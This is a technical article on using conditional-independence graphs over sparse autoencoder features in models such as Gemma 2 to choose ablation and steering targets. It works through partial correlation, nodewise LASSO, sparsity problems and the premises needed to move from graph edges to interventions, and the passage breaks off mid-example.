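# Choosing Steering and Ablation Targets from Conditional-Independence Graphs over Activations

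## Activations, interventions and conditional independence

A conditional-independence graph, or dependence graph, joins two variables with a line unless they are independent given the values of all the others. Some researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, now estimate such graphs over activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. The graph can be used to pick a target, a part of the network to switch off, overwrite or strengthen in order to change the network's behavior. Each such intervention requires at least one extra run of the network, whereas activations can be recorded during ordinary runs with little extra computation. This makes it attractive to choose targets from the recordings alone.

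The simplest way to choose an ablation target, which needs no graph, is to pick a feature whose activity rises and falls with a behavior. Ablating such a feature (setting it to zero, say) may barely change the behavior. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example. Guo and colleagues ranked the internal features of Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, by how strongly each feature's recorded activity was associated with the model's answers to questions about national languages. On the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed that probability, while ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403 with an edit only a quarter as large. They picked this example after their main analyses to illustrate the gap between association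 and effect, so it doesn't show how often that gap occurs.

Association can also identify features that matter to the model's behavior. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports that accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4% after ablating nine features selected for their association with a task the model must pick up from its prompt. Ablating random sets of nine features with similar frequency and strength of activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average. The engineer's question therefore has no general answer, and it is useful to know what separates cases where association identifies the right features from cases where it doesn't.

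### The residual stream and SAE features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every token position it maintains a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers. Researchers have known this vector as the residual stream since at least Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the update at layer l and token position t in a form equivalent to this:

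h(l, t) = h(l−1, t) + a(l, t) + m(l, t)

Here h is the residual stream, a is the output of an attention block, and m is the output of a small feedforward network, or MLP. The attention block takes in the stream at position t and all earlier positions, which is how information passes from one word to another. The MLP takes in the stream only at position t. Both blocks add to the stream rather than overwriting it, so *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares it to a shared memory. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

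The individual coordinates of h are hard to interpret, because a network represents many more concepts than it has coordinates and spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites h as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. In the notation of Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*:

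z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector h has d entries and z has D entries, with D far larger than d. The matrices W and the vectors b are learned, and σ is a nonlinear function. Training minimizes the squared distance between h and its reconstruction ĥ, plus a penalty that keeps most of z at zero. Each entry zₖ is one SAE feature, and its size is the feature's activity on that token. Each feature adds its decoder direction dₖ, scaled by zₖ, to the reconstruction, so ĥ = b_dec + Σ zₖdₖ. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) therefore treats a feature as having two parts, encoder weights that determine when it is active and a decoder direction that determines what it adds to the stream. The reconstruction is imperfect, so part of h, called the SAE error, belongs to no feature.

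These lists are long. The public SAE that Tan, He and colleagues (2026) search in *SAEScientist-Bench* has 131,072 features for a single layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT, the instruction-tuned version of the model above.

### Ablation, steering and patching

To ablate feature k at a token position is to replace its activity zₖ with some reference value r and leave everything else in the stream alone, the SAE error included:

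h ← h + (r − zₖ)dₖ

With r = 0 the edit subtracts exactly what the feature contributed, and the later layers run on the remainder, as *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes it. The choice of r gives the three common variants:

- **Zero ablation** uses r = 0. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) objects that zero is an arbitrary value for a network component, with no reason to expect it to be neutral. The objection seems weaker for SAE features, which are at zero on most tokens anyway.
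- **Mean ablation** uses the feature's average over some reference set of inputs.
- **Resample ablation** uses the value that the feature takes on a different input.

The variants can give different results for the same feature. Suppose a feature has activity 5 on every prompt in the reference set. Zero ablation sets it to 0, while mean ablation leaves it at 5. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) makes the general point that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the inputs and preserve what is constant. A report that ablating a feature had no effect is therefore hard to interpret unless it includes the reference value and the inputs.

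Steering adds a direction to the stream instead of removing one:

h ← h + αd

The number α sets the strength, and d may be a decoder direction or any other vector of the right dimension. Tan and colleagues added the direction of a single feature in Gemma-2-9B-IT, and the model replied in Portuguese to an English request to introduce itself. Steering can introduce a feature that was absent or push one well past any value it takes in ordinary text, whereas zero ablation can act only on features that are already active on the input.

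Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one activation with the saved version. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", the patched activation had something to do with which landmark the sentence was about. Patching preserves whatever the two prompts share, such as being in English and asking for a location, which makes it more precise than zero ablation.

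Patching an activation from a corrupted prompt into a clean one tests whether the activation is necessary for the behavior, while patching from clean into corrupted tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with logic gates. If either of two components is enough to produce a behavior, corrupting one at a time shows no effect because the other still produces it. If the behavior needs both, restoring one at a time shows no effect. Single interventions can therefore miss components that matter. The remedy is to intervene on combinations of components, but there are a great many of them.

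### Partial correlation and the dependence graph

The correlation of two variables is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1. The made-up recordings below are for three features, X, Y and Z, on eight tokens. Z is either off (0) or on (1).

| Z | Values of (X, Y) on four tokens |
|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1), (3, 3) |
| 1 | (7, 7), (7, 9), (9, 7), (9, 9) |

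Across all eight tokens, X and Y each have mean 5 and variance 10. Their covariance is 9, so their correlation is 0.9. This relationship disappears within either row of the table. When Z = 0, tokens with X = 1 and tokens with X = 3 are each equally likely to have Y = 1 or Y = 3. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, meaning that P(X, Y | Z) = P(X | Z) P(Y | Z). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) also gives the older expression, that Z "screens off" one variable from the other.

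Partial correlation turns the idea into a number. Fit X by a linear regression on Z, fit Y by a linear regression on Z, and correlate the leftovers. With a single controlling variable there is a shortcut, where r stands for an ordinary correlation:

r(XY given Z) = (r(XY) − r(XZ) r(YZ)) / √((1 − r(XZ)²)(1 − r(YZ)²))

In the table, r(XZ) and r(YZ) are both about 0.949, and their product is 0.9, so the numerator is zero. Z accounts for all of the 0.9 correlation between X and Y. The same formula gives a partial correlation of about 0.69 both between X and Z given Y and between Y and Z given X.

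The dependence graph for the three features therefore has a line between X and Z and a line between Z and Y, but none between X and Y. The missing lines matter most when reading such a graph. If every path between two variables passes through some set of other variables, the two are independent given that set. A line has no direction and means only that some dependence remains after controlling for every other variable in the graph.

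A zero partial correlation guarantees conditional independence when the variables are jointly Gaussian, but not in general. For example, if X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y = X², their correlation is zero even though X determines Y. Larger graphs also require controlling for many thousands of other features, so researchers use approximate estimators. *preliminary results on building graphs from saes* and *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* both construct graphs at that scale with sparse regressions, and the first warns that SAE activations are not Gaussian.

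### Observing a value and setting it

Suppose the engineer wants to lower Y and considers forcing X down. In the recordings, Y averages 2 on tokens with X = 1 and 8 on tokens with X = 9, but forcing X to 1 would not necessarily bring Y down to 2. In standard notation, P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among cases where X happened to be x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y when something outside the system forces X to be x.

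*Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Galles and Pearl, 2013) defines the do-operation on a system of equations, one for each variable. The operation replaces the equation that normally determines X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged, and the new system is then solved. Their example is a garden sprinkler whose use depends on the season. Someone who sees the sprinkler on can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who turns it on by hand can infer neither, because the season no longer affects the sprinkler's state.

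Applied to the eight tokens, the definition gives an answer that depends on the wiring. Say that Z feeds into both X and Y, and that X and Y do not feed into each other. Then

P(y | X = x) = Σ P(z | x) P(y | z)

P(y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(z) P(y | z)

with both sums running over the values of z. Observing X = 1 makes Z = 0 certain. Setting X = 1 leaves Z at its usual half-and-half split, and the average of Y stays at 5. The engineer has achieved nothing. Now say instead that X feeds into Z and Z feeds into Y. Setting X = 1 switches Z off, and Y averages 2, just as in the recordings. Both wirings are compatible with the same eight tokens, the same correlations and the same dependence graph. No amount of further recording from these three features would tell them apart.

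An engineer can literally carry out the do-operation in a neural network. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a network as a set of equations of this kind. Zeroing a neuron is a hard intervention, which cuts the neuron off from its usual causes, and patching replaces an internal value for one run. After steering, the stream still depends on the input, so steering fits the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description of a soft intervention, which shifts a variable without cutting it off from its causes.

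A trained network of this kind is also deterministic, so the input and the intervention together determine every activation. The recorded activations vary only because the inputs vary, and this variation produces every correlation and every edge in a dependence graph. Running different text through the same network can therefore produce a different graph.

### The cost of search

*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) compares artificial networks with brains, where recording and perturbing activity has always been difficult. In an artificial network, an experimenter can record every unit at once and set any of them to any value. The wiring is also known. McGrath and colleagues write that "the compute graph is the causal graph", since the code contains the equations that produce each activation. If Z is in an earlier layer than X, then X cannot feed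 into Z at the same token position or any earlier one, so an engineer can rule out influence in that direction without an experiment.

A network's known wiring limits what could affect what, but it doesn't show which effects are large enough to matter, because almost everything in one layer has some path to almost everything in the next. An engineer who can intervene anywhere could measure those effects directly, without inferring them from correlations. The argument for using observational structure is that trying every intervention would take too much time and compute.

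Testing each feature of a 131,072-feature SAE alone on 1,000 prompts takes about 131 million runs of the model. The SAE has 8.6 billion pairs of features and around 375 trillion sets of three. Two SAEs of this size on different layers have about 17 billion possible connections between their features. Yin and colleagues argue that in circuit discovery, the search for the subnetwork behind a behavior, intervening once per candidate connection takes more compute as the number of components grows and becomes impractical at SAE scale. Collecting observational data takes one forward pass per input, and the recorded activations can be reused for any number of analyses. The analyses also take compute, which for the regression that Yin and colleagues use grows with the square of the number of features per layer.

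The raw counts overstate how many features are worth ablating. In the Gemma 2 27B recordings used in *preliminary results on building graphs from saes*, only about 134 of some 131,000 features were active on an average token. Zero-ablating an inactive feature does nothing, so a ten-token prompt has at most about 1,300 features worth ablating. Steering can also turn on inactive features, so this does not reduce the number of candidates for steering.

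Gradients are a more serious alternative to observational methods. Attribution patching uses one backward pass per prompt to estimate the effect of a small change to each feature in a layer. Guo and colleagues compared gradient estimates with real ablations of single features in four models. Among ablations that had any effect, the estimates had the correct sign in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for predictions from a linear regression on recorded activity. An engineer with full access to the model and a single number to measure, such as the probability of one answer, should probably compute the gradient before estimating any graph.

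The argument about search effort is stronger where gradients work less well. Gradient estimates are local, and when Guo and colleagues steered at five times a feature's maximum recorded activity, the estimates were off by more than half the size of the real effect for most of the features they tested. First-order estimates also miss interactions between features, and there is no obvious quantity to differentiate for behaviors that show only over a long generated text.

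### Worth testing and safe to rely on

A dependence graph can "justify" a target in the sense that the target is worth testing, or in the stronger sense that it is safe to rely on. A target is worth testing if an experiment on it is more likely to give a useful result than an experiment on whatever the engineer would have tried otherwise. It is safe to rely on if the engineer can predict what the intervention will do, including its direction, rough size and side effects on untried inputs, well enough to use it without checking each time. A mistake about the first wastes one experiment, while a mistake about the second affects a deployed system.

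Suppose that 20 of the 131,072 features would each reduce some unwanted behavior if ablated, and that a graph yields a shortlist of 100 features containing 10 of the 20. Ablating a feature picked at random would reduce the behavior about once in 6,500 tries, compared with once in ten for a feature picked from the shortlist. That improvement justifies testing the shortlist, but an engineer who ablated one feature from it and shipped the result without a test would still be wrong nine times out of ten.

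Researchers already separate finding candidate targets from testing them. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory experiments, which sweep over components to generate hypotheses, from confirmatory ones, which test an existing hypothesis. Guo and colleagues distinguish observation from intervention. In their view, scores computed from recordings are useful for finding candidates, but claims about an intervention's effects need evidence about that intervention. A more ambitious position is that a graph could justify relying on targets without testing each one. That holds only if the assumptions linking independence in the recordings to effects in the network are true.

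## How dependence graphs over activations are estimated and what an edge means

The shortcut formula for partial correlation applies to three features, two being compared and one being controlled for. In a graph over 131,072 SAE features, each edge between two features depends on controlling for the other 131,070. Statisticians do this with the covariance matrix S, whose entry in row a and column b is the covariance of variables a and b, and its inverse K, the precision matrix.

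### Zeros in the inverse covariance matrix

If the variables are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, their probability density is

p(x) ∝ exp(−½ Σ K_ab x_a x_b)

with the sum running over every a and b. The variables x₁ and x₂ appear together only in terms that contain K₁₂. If K₁₂ is zero, the density splits into one factor without x₂ and another without x₁. With the remaining variables held fixed, that split is exactly what independence requires. If K₁₂ is not zero, the two variables keep a correlation of

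−K₁₂ / √(K₁₁ K₂₂)

whatever values the others take. This is their partial correlation. For Gaussian variables, then, the dependence graph has a line for every nonzero entry of K off the diagonal.

The eight tokens from the earlier example give these matrices, with columns in the order X, Y, Z:

| Row | Covariance matrix S | Inverse K |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 9, 1.5 | 1, 0, −6 |
| Y | 9, 10, 1.5 | 0, 1, −6 |
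| Z | 1.5, 1.5, 0.25 | −6, −6, 76 |

X and Y have a covariance of 9, but their entry in the inverse covariance matrix is 0. The partial correlation of X and Z is 6/√76, or 0.69, as before. These features are not Gaussian, so the zero alone does not prove that X and Y are independent given Z, but we already saw from the list of tokens that they are.

K also determines the best linear prediction of each variable from all the others. In the prediction of variable a, the coefficient on variable b is −K_ab/K_aa. For X, the coefficients are 0 on Y and 6 on Z. Finding the nonzero entries in a row of K is therefore the same as finding which variables are useful predictors in a regression. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006) built their method on this equivalence in *High-Dimensional Graphs and Variable Selection with the Lasso*.

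### Nodewise LASSO

Computing S from the recordings and inverting it fails when there are fewer observations than variables, because S then has no inverse. Even with plenty of text, sampling noise would leave almost none of the 17 billion entries at exactly zero, and the graph would join everything to everything. An estimator has to push small entries to zero. The standard one, according to *A Partial Correlation Spike-and-Slab Estimator for Sparse Gaussian Graphical Models* (2026), is the graphical lasso, which fits the whole of K at once and charges a penalty for the size of its entries. The work on SAE features uses Meinshausen and Bühlmann's method instead, which handles one variable (one node of the graph) at a time:

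1. Rescale all variables to the same variance, since the result would otherwise depend on their units.
2. For each variable a, choose coefficients θ on all the other variables to minimize (1/n) Σ (x_a − Σ θ_b x_b)² + λ Σ |θ_b|. The outer sum in the first term runs over the n observations, and the other two sums run over the variables b.
3. List as neighbors of a every b whose coefficient is not zero.
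4. Combine the lists. The AND rule joins a and b only if each is on the other's list, and the OR rule joins them if either is.

The first term in step 2 is the squared prediction error. The second is the LASSO penalty, and λ sets its strength. The penalty is proportional to the absolute value of a coefficient, so shrinking the coefficient by a given amount reduces the penalty equally however small the coefficient already is. As a result, weak predictors get coefficients of exactly zero. With a single predictor whose correlation with x_a is r, the fitted coefficient is r moved toward zero by λ/2, or zero if r is smaller than that. Applied to the eight tokens with λ = 0.2, the regression for X gives Z a coefficient of 0.85 and Y a coefficient of 0. The regression for Z gives X and Y a coefficient of 0.45 each. Either rule then gives the correct graph, X–Z–Y. Without the penalty, Z's coefficient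 in the first regression would have been 0.95, so LASSO coefficients also understate the strength of real relationships.

The choice of λ matters a great deal. A natural choice is the value that predicts new data best, which is what cross-validation looks for. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that this value gives the wrong graph. Their example has one correlated pair among a growing number of unrelated variables, and the probability of listing the wrong neighbors for a member of the pair goes to 1 as the data grow. A small λ shrinks the one real coefficient less, which improves prediction, but it also lets in many noise variables with small coefficients. They propose a larger value:

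λ = 2 σ_a q / √n

where σ_a is the standard deviation of x_a, p is the number of variables, and q is the level that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability α/(2p²). Under their assumptions, this keeps the probability of joining any two unconnected parts of the graph below α. For 131,072 features and α = 0.05, q is about 7. With 200 observations, a lone predictor would then need a correlation of at least 0.49 to survive.

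Those assumptions include independent Gaussian observations, few neighbors per variable, and no variable that the others almost determine, which rules out duplicate features. They also include a condition that is easy to overlook, which the following example violates. Suppose that feature a rises equally with two unrelated features c and d, and that feature b is nearly 0.7c + 0.7d. Given c and d, b adds no information about a. But a coefficient of 1 on b gives nearly the same prediction as 0.7 on c and 0.7 on d, with a penalty of λ instead of 1.4λ, so the regression wrongly selects b as a neighbor. More data doesn't help, since Meinshausen and Bühlmann show that in such cases the probability of avoiding false neighbors falls to zero as the sample grows. A broad SAE feature that is active whenever either of two narrower ones is active could have the same effect as b.

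The method works well when the conditions hold. In a simulation with 1,000 variables, 1,747 true edges and only 600 observations, it found 1,109 of the edges and added two false ones.

### Graphs over SAE features

*preliminary results on building graphs from saes*, a LessWrong post, applied nodewise LASSO to about 131,000 features from layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B. The text came from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, with 200 activation samples per feature. Regressing each feature on all the others would have taken too much computation, so the author first computed correlations between features and kept, for each feature, only the strongest few that passed a significance test corrected for the number of comparisons. The author then ran the LASSO on these candidates, sweeping over penalties for each feature, and combined the resulting lists by the AND rule.

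The author repeated the whole procedure on 30 random samples. Each repeat had a control run in which the author shuffled each feature's activations separately, which destroys any relation between features. Lines that turn up in the shuffled data give an estimate of how many turn up by chance:

| Seen in at least this many of 30 repeats | Lines found | Lines expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 |
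| 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| 3 | 31,429 | 110 |
| 5 | 15,165 | 1 |
| 10 | 5,286 | 0 |
| 20 | 1,389 | 0 |
| 30 | 302 | 0 |

Chance alone would produce about 96% of the edges that appear in at least one of the 30 repeats. Keeping only edges that appear at least twice lowers the estimated share of false edges to 3.5%, well under the chosen limit of 10%, and leaves 57,047 edges, less than one per feature on average. Only 302 edges appear in all 30 repeats, and they connect 227 features.

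The author inspected those 227 by hand. The largest connected group has 98 features and contains looser clusters, some around proper names or punctuation and others with no clear theme. Smaller groups are easier to interpret. One covers possessive pronouns, another forms of "to be", and another negations such as "not" and "didn't". Many of the smallest groups appear to be duplicate features. A line's strength was only weakly related to how closely the two features' decoder directions align, so the graph reflects more than the SAE's weights. The author calls the work a proof of concept and notes that the most stable lines mostly connect basic grammar features.

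The second study, *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Its abstract describes a similar method that also uses nodewise LASSO and a null calibrated by resampling, but screens by support (presumably the tokens on which a feature is active) instead of correlation. The study applies this method to Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma models, on FineWeb and WMDP-bio, a dataset about hazardous biology. The graphs were sparse, stable and modular, and many neighborhoods linked features with related meanings. Neither decoder similarity nor raw correlation explained them well.

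Neither the post nor the abstract reports an intervention, and the post's list of next steps doesn't include ablating or steering features chosen by their place in the graph. The two studies establish that SAE features have reproducible structure beyond pairwise correlation. Using the graph to choose targets requires such structure, but finding it is only weak evidence of how good the targets would be.

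### Activations that are almost all zeros

All the theory so far concerns Gaussian variables, but 99.9% of feature activations in the Gemma 2 27B recordings are zero, which makes large correlations more likely to arise by chance. If two unrelated features are treated as simply on or off, and each is on for 10 of 10,000 tokens, there is about a 1% chance that they are both on for some token. A single overlap gives a correlation of about 0.1. The cutoff from Meinshausen and Bühlmann's formula would be 0.07 here. Unrelated Gaussian variables would exceed it between one and two times in a trillion, but among 8.6 billion pairs of these features, around 86 million would exceed it by chance. The shuffled control in the LessWrong post addresses this problem well because shuffling preserves each feature's zeros and so produces chance overlaps at the same rate.

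Sparsity can also hide a relationship. If two features are each active on one token in a thousand and never on the same token, they are not independent, but their correlation is only −0.001. By the same formula, detecting that correlation would take nearly 50 million tokens. SAEs are known to create such pairs. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes feature absorption, in which a feature for "Cities in USA" does not fire on "New York" because a feature specific to that city fires instead. The SAE's sparsity penalty causes this. A graph built from linear regressions could easily have no edge between these two features, even though the SAE has split one concept between them.

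Even with unlimited data, an estimated graph can contain wrong edges. Loh and Wainwright (2013), in *Structure estimation for discrete graphical models*, computed the inverse covariance matrix K for binary variables whose true dependence graph they knew. For four variables in a chain, K was zero exactly where the graph had no edge, as in the Gaussian case. For four variables in a ring, K had no zeros. Opposite corners of the ring are independent given the other two variables, but their partial correlation is not zero, so linear regression would put an edge between them. Adding the product of one opposite pair as a fifth variable restored the zero for the other pair. For 131,072 features there are 8.6 billion such products, and an engineer would not know in advance which to add.

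Loh and Wainwright proved that small variants of nodewise regression still recover the correct graph when it is a tree (a graph with no cycles) or when its parts meet only at single variables. They warn that the method is generically inconsistent for other graphs. A tree on 227 features has at most 226 edges, so the SAE graph, with 302 edges, is not a tree, and the guarantee could cover it only if its parts meet at single variables.

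Meinshausen and Bühlmann got a more encouraging result when they added long-tailed noise to their simulated data. The share of false edges rose only from 0.8% to 1.4% under the OR rule and from 4.8% to 5.2% under the AND rule. But their variables were still Gaussian underneath, so they fit the theory much better than a variable that is zero 999 times in 1,000. For SAE features, the presence or absence of an edge is only weak evidence about conditional independence.

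### What resampling leaves untested

An edge that appears in all 30 repeats is unlikely to be a sampling accident, but it can still be wrong because some errors recur in every repeat.

Correlation screening can remove true edges. Let A and B be unrelated Gaussian variables with variance 1, and let C be A + B plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. A and B have a correlation of zero, but their partial correlation given C is −0.5, because for a fixed C a higher A tends to come with a lower B. The true dependence graph joins A and B, but a correlation screen would remove the pair before the regression. Screening can also add false edges. If it removes a feature that explains why two others move together, the regression can no longer control for that feature. The LessWrong author accepts this limitation and describes the graph as a sparser version of the correlation structure. *Prior-informed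 conditional Gaussian graphical models* (2026), which studies protein networks, offers a way to reduce the risk with a screen that keeps any pair independently supported by prior knowledge, however low its correlation. For a neural network, the weights could supply that support.

The repeats also all use the same corpus. The abstract of *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* reports some structure common to FineWeb and WMDP-bio and some specific to each. This is expected when the input text is the only source of variation, but it means that a graph estimated from web pages may be a poor guide to features that matter in biology questions. Part of the structure may also come from how well the text matches the SAE's training data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions that pairs of features should satisfy if an SAE is optimal. It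 found that more pairs violated these conditions as the input text became less similar to the SAE's training data.

The graph also depends on the choice of SAE, because training a new one on the same activations from a different random starting point gives a different set of features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) separates features that reappear across such runs from those that rarely do, although the unstable ones tend to occupy the same region of activation space each time. A feature that exists in only one SAE can still have edges that appear in all 30 text samples. Repeating the analysis with a second SAE would therefore be a more demanding test than adding another text sample.

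None of these checks would make an edge evidence that one feature affects another. In the LessWrong graph, all the features belong to one layer, and the encoder computes them together from the same residual-stream vector, so no feature is an input to any other at the same token. Even a stable edge between two features therefore cannot mean that one activates the other. It must come from something they share, such as earlier computation, the input text or the SAE's way of dividing up concepts.

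Edges in a graph across layers could at least reflect influence. CircuitLasso (Yin et al.) uses LASSO regressions to connect features in different layers. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz, 2026) learns a directed graph over SAE features.

### Graphs from co-occurrence and decoder weights

Many feature graphs don't control for other features. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) connected features in adjacent layers using correlation measures, which took less compute than causal measurements and covered all the features instead of only those active on one prompt. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, used co-occurrence in a biology textbook. Their score for two features is the number of sentences in which both are active divided by the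 number in which at least one is. This excludes sentences where neither is active, so they can't dominate the score. But two features that co-occur only because of a third will still get an edge.

Winnicki and colleagues drew a second graph over the same features, with arrows from one layer to the next. It relies on a transcoder, a sparse network that approximates the model's computation between two layers. An arrow means that some transcoder unit reads from the first feature's direction and writes to the second's, and that the activity on a chosen sentence supports this path. Neither graph involves an intervention. The co-occurrence graph shows which concepts the textbook mentions together, while the transcoder graph proposes a route by which one feature could affect another.

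Researchers can also build a graph without running the model. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) did this in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* by comparing decoder directions in Gemma 2 2B. For each residual-stream feature, they found the feature with the most similar direction in each of the previous layer's residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Chaining these matches from layer to layer gives a flow graph that traces where a feature came from. The comparison uses no text, so the graph depends on no corpus except the one used to train the SAEs.

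Laptev and colleagues tested their graph by intervention, which the two studies of dependence graphs did not do. They removed a matched predecessor from the activations and checked whether the later feature switched off. It did so much more often when they removed the best match than when they removed one picked at random from the five best, at least when the match was in the residual stream. They then used flow graphs to suppress talk of scientific concepts in generated text. Intervening on matched features in several layers worked better than intervening only on the initial features. When they tried to promote a topic, intervening in several layers strengthened it but could make the text less coherent.

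In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) measured how much a graph of this kind misses. They looked for triples in which a residual-stream feature and an MLP feature together predict a target feature in the next layer's residual stream. They ranked candidates by a score, computed from recorded activations, that is high when the two features together predict more than their separate contributions would suggest. Then they ablated the MLP feature and counted the effect as strong if the target moved by at least two of its standard deviations.

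In Pythia-160M, a small open model, 38,125 of 262,735 candidate triples (14.5%) had strong effects. In 88% of those, neither the residual-stream feature nor the MLP feature had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the target. With a threshold of 0.4, this was still true of 62%. Among triples where the MLP feature and the target had a similarity of at least 0.7, 70% had strong effects. High similarity is therefore a good reason to test a connection, but skipping connections with low similarity would miss most of the strong effects.

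The result was less pronounced in the larger Gemma-3-4B, where 54% of the strong effects fell below 0.7 on both measures. A shortlist based on similarity between MLP feature and target would have contained 68% of the strong effects. Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates in that model. In both models, the counts cover only triples proposed by their activity score, so they omit strong effects that the score missed.

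### Graphs from ablations

The most direct way to decide whether to draw an edge from one feature to another is to remove the first and see whether the second changes. *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* did this for every SAE feature in every layer of GPT-2 small, on a single prompt. It set one feature at a time to zero, recorded how the next layer's features changed, and kept only the largest effects. An edge in this graph means that zeroing the first feature changed the second. The method does not require assuming that variables are Gaussian or screening features by correlation, but it takes one run of the model per feature, and the resulting graph describes only that prompt.

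The method found four chains of features on the prompt "Copyright (C", which the model completes with a closing parenthesis 82% of the time. The author interpreted one chain as concerning parentheses, two as concerning words beginning with C, and one as concerning acronyms. The author then ablated each chain on a new prompt and compared the effect with that of ablating the same number of arbitrary features in the same layers. Ablating the parenthesis chain reduced the probability of a closing parenthesis from 42.2% to zero, while ablating arbitrary features reduced it by 3 percentage points. The acronym chain did about as well. On the prompt for the two C-word chains, ablating either chain removed the top completion, "NET", but so did ablating arbitrary features. Even a graph made entirely of measured effects can therefore lead to targets that work no better than random ones on a new prompt.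 Averaged over hundreds of web text snippets, the ablations showed no clear effect beyond noise.

An ablation graph also depends on the SAE used to measure the effects. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied TopK SAEs, which give every feature a score and keep only the k highest at each token. In five public pairs of SAEs on small Pythia models, setting one feature to zero changed which features the next layer's SAE kept in 74% to 89% of cases. When that happened, features that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the measured change on average. A slight increase in score can take a feature just below the cutoff from zero to a substantial value. In a pair of SAEs without such a cutoff, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change.

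These jumps also affect attribution graphs, which use derivatives to estimate all the effects without running each ablation. The usual version assumes that the same features stay active. For one pair of SAEs on Pythia-70M, its typical error was 74% of the size of the true change, and Li reduced that to 12% by predicting which features would cross the cutoff. But when Li used both versions to predict how the ablations would change the model's choice between singular and plural verbs, the corrected version did worse. The features that switched on and off implied a bigger change in the residual stream than had occurred in the model. Some of the arrows in these graphs are therefore effects of the SAE's cutoff, and an engineer who follows them could choose a target that affects the SAE's features more than it affects the model.

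## The argument from a dependence graph to an intervention target

Suppose that an engineer wants a model to refuse fewer harmless requests. The engineer records several thousand SAE features together with one further variable R, the log-probability of a refusal, and estimates a dependence graph over all of them. The graph has a line between R and a feature F. To conclude, without trying it, that ablating F will change R by a predicted amount, the engineer has to accept six premises:

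1. **Correct graph.** The lines match the conditional dependences that unlimited data of the same kind would show.
2. **Causal Markov condition.** Some causal graph describes the variables. This is a directed graph without cycles in which an arrow marks a direct effect, and each variable is independent of its non-effects given its direct causes.
3. **Causal sufficiency.** Every common cause of two variables in the graph is itself in the graph.
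4. **Faithfulness.** Every independence in the data follows from the causal graph, and none comes from effects that happen to cancel.
5. **Separate manipulation.** The engineer can change F without also changing anything that F does not affect.
6. **Stable effect.** The effect is the same at the strength and on the inputs that the engineer will use.

If all six premises hold, acting on F moves R as the causal graph predicts. More data and better estimators help only with the correctness of the graph. The Markov condition, sufficiency and faithfulness connect independence in the recordings to arrows in the causal graph, and the last two premises connect those arrows to actual edits. Tench and Demeester (2026) write in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery* that such assumptions are often impossible to verify in practice, with causal sufficiency as their example. In a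 neural network, an engineer could check many of them by intervening, but those checks would use up the runs the graph was meant to save.

If a premise is false, F may still be a good target, but we lose the guarantee we would need to rely on it without testing. To use the graph for a shortlist, we only need the premises to be close enough to the truth that the shortlist is better than one chosen another way.

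The argument also requires the graph to include R, the variable for the behavior. Without it, no edge connects a feature to the behavior, so the graph can't be used to identify a target. The LessWrong graph of Gemma 2 27B contains only features. Someone could still pick a feature whose label sounds relevant, but that choice would rest mostly on the label.

### Effects without a line, and lines without an effect

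Even when the graph is correct and the Markov condition, sufficiency and faithfulness all hold, a line to the behavior is not the same as an effect on it. Take a chain X→M→Y of three features:

M = 0.8X + e₁

Y = 0.5M + e₂

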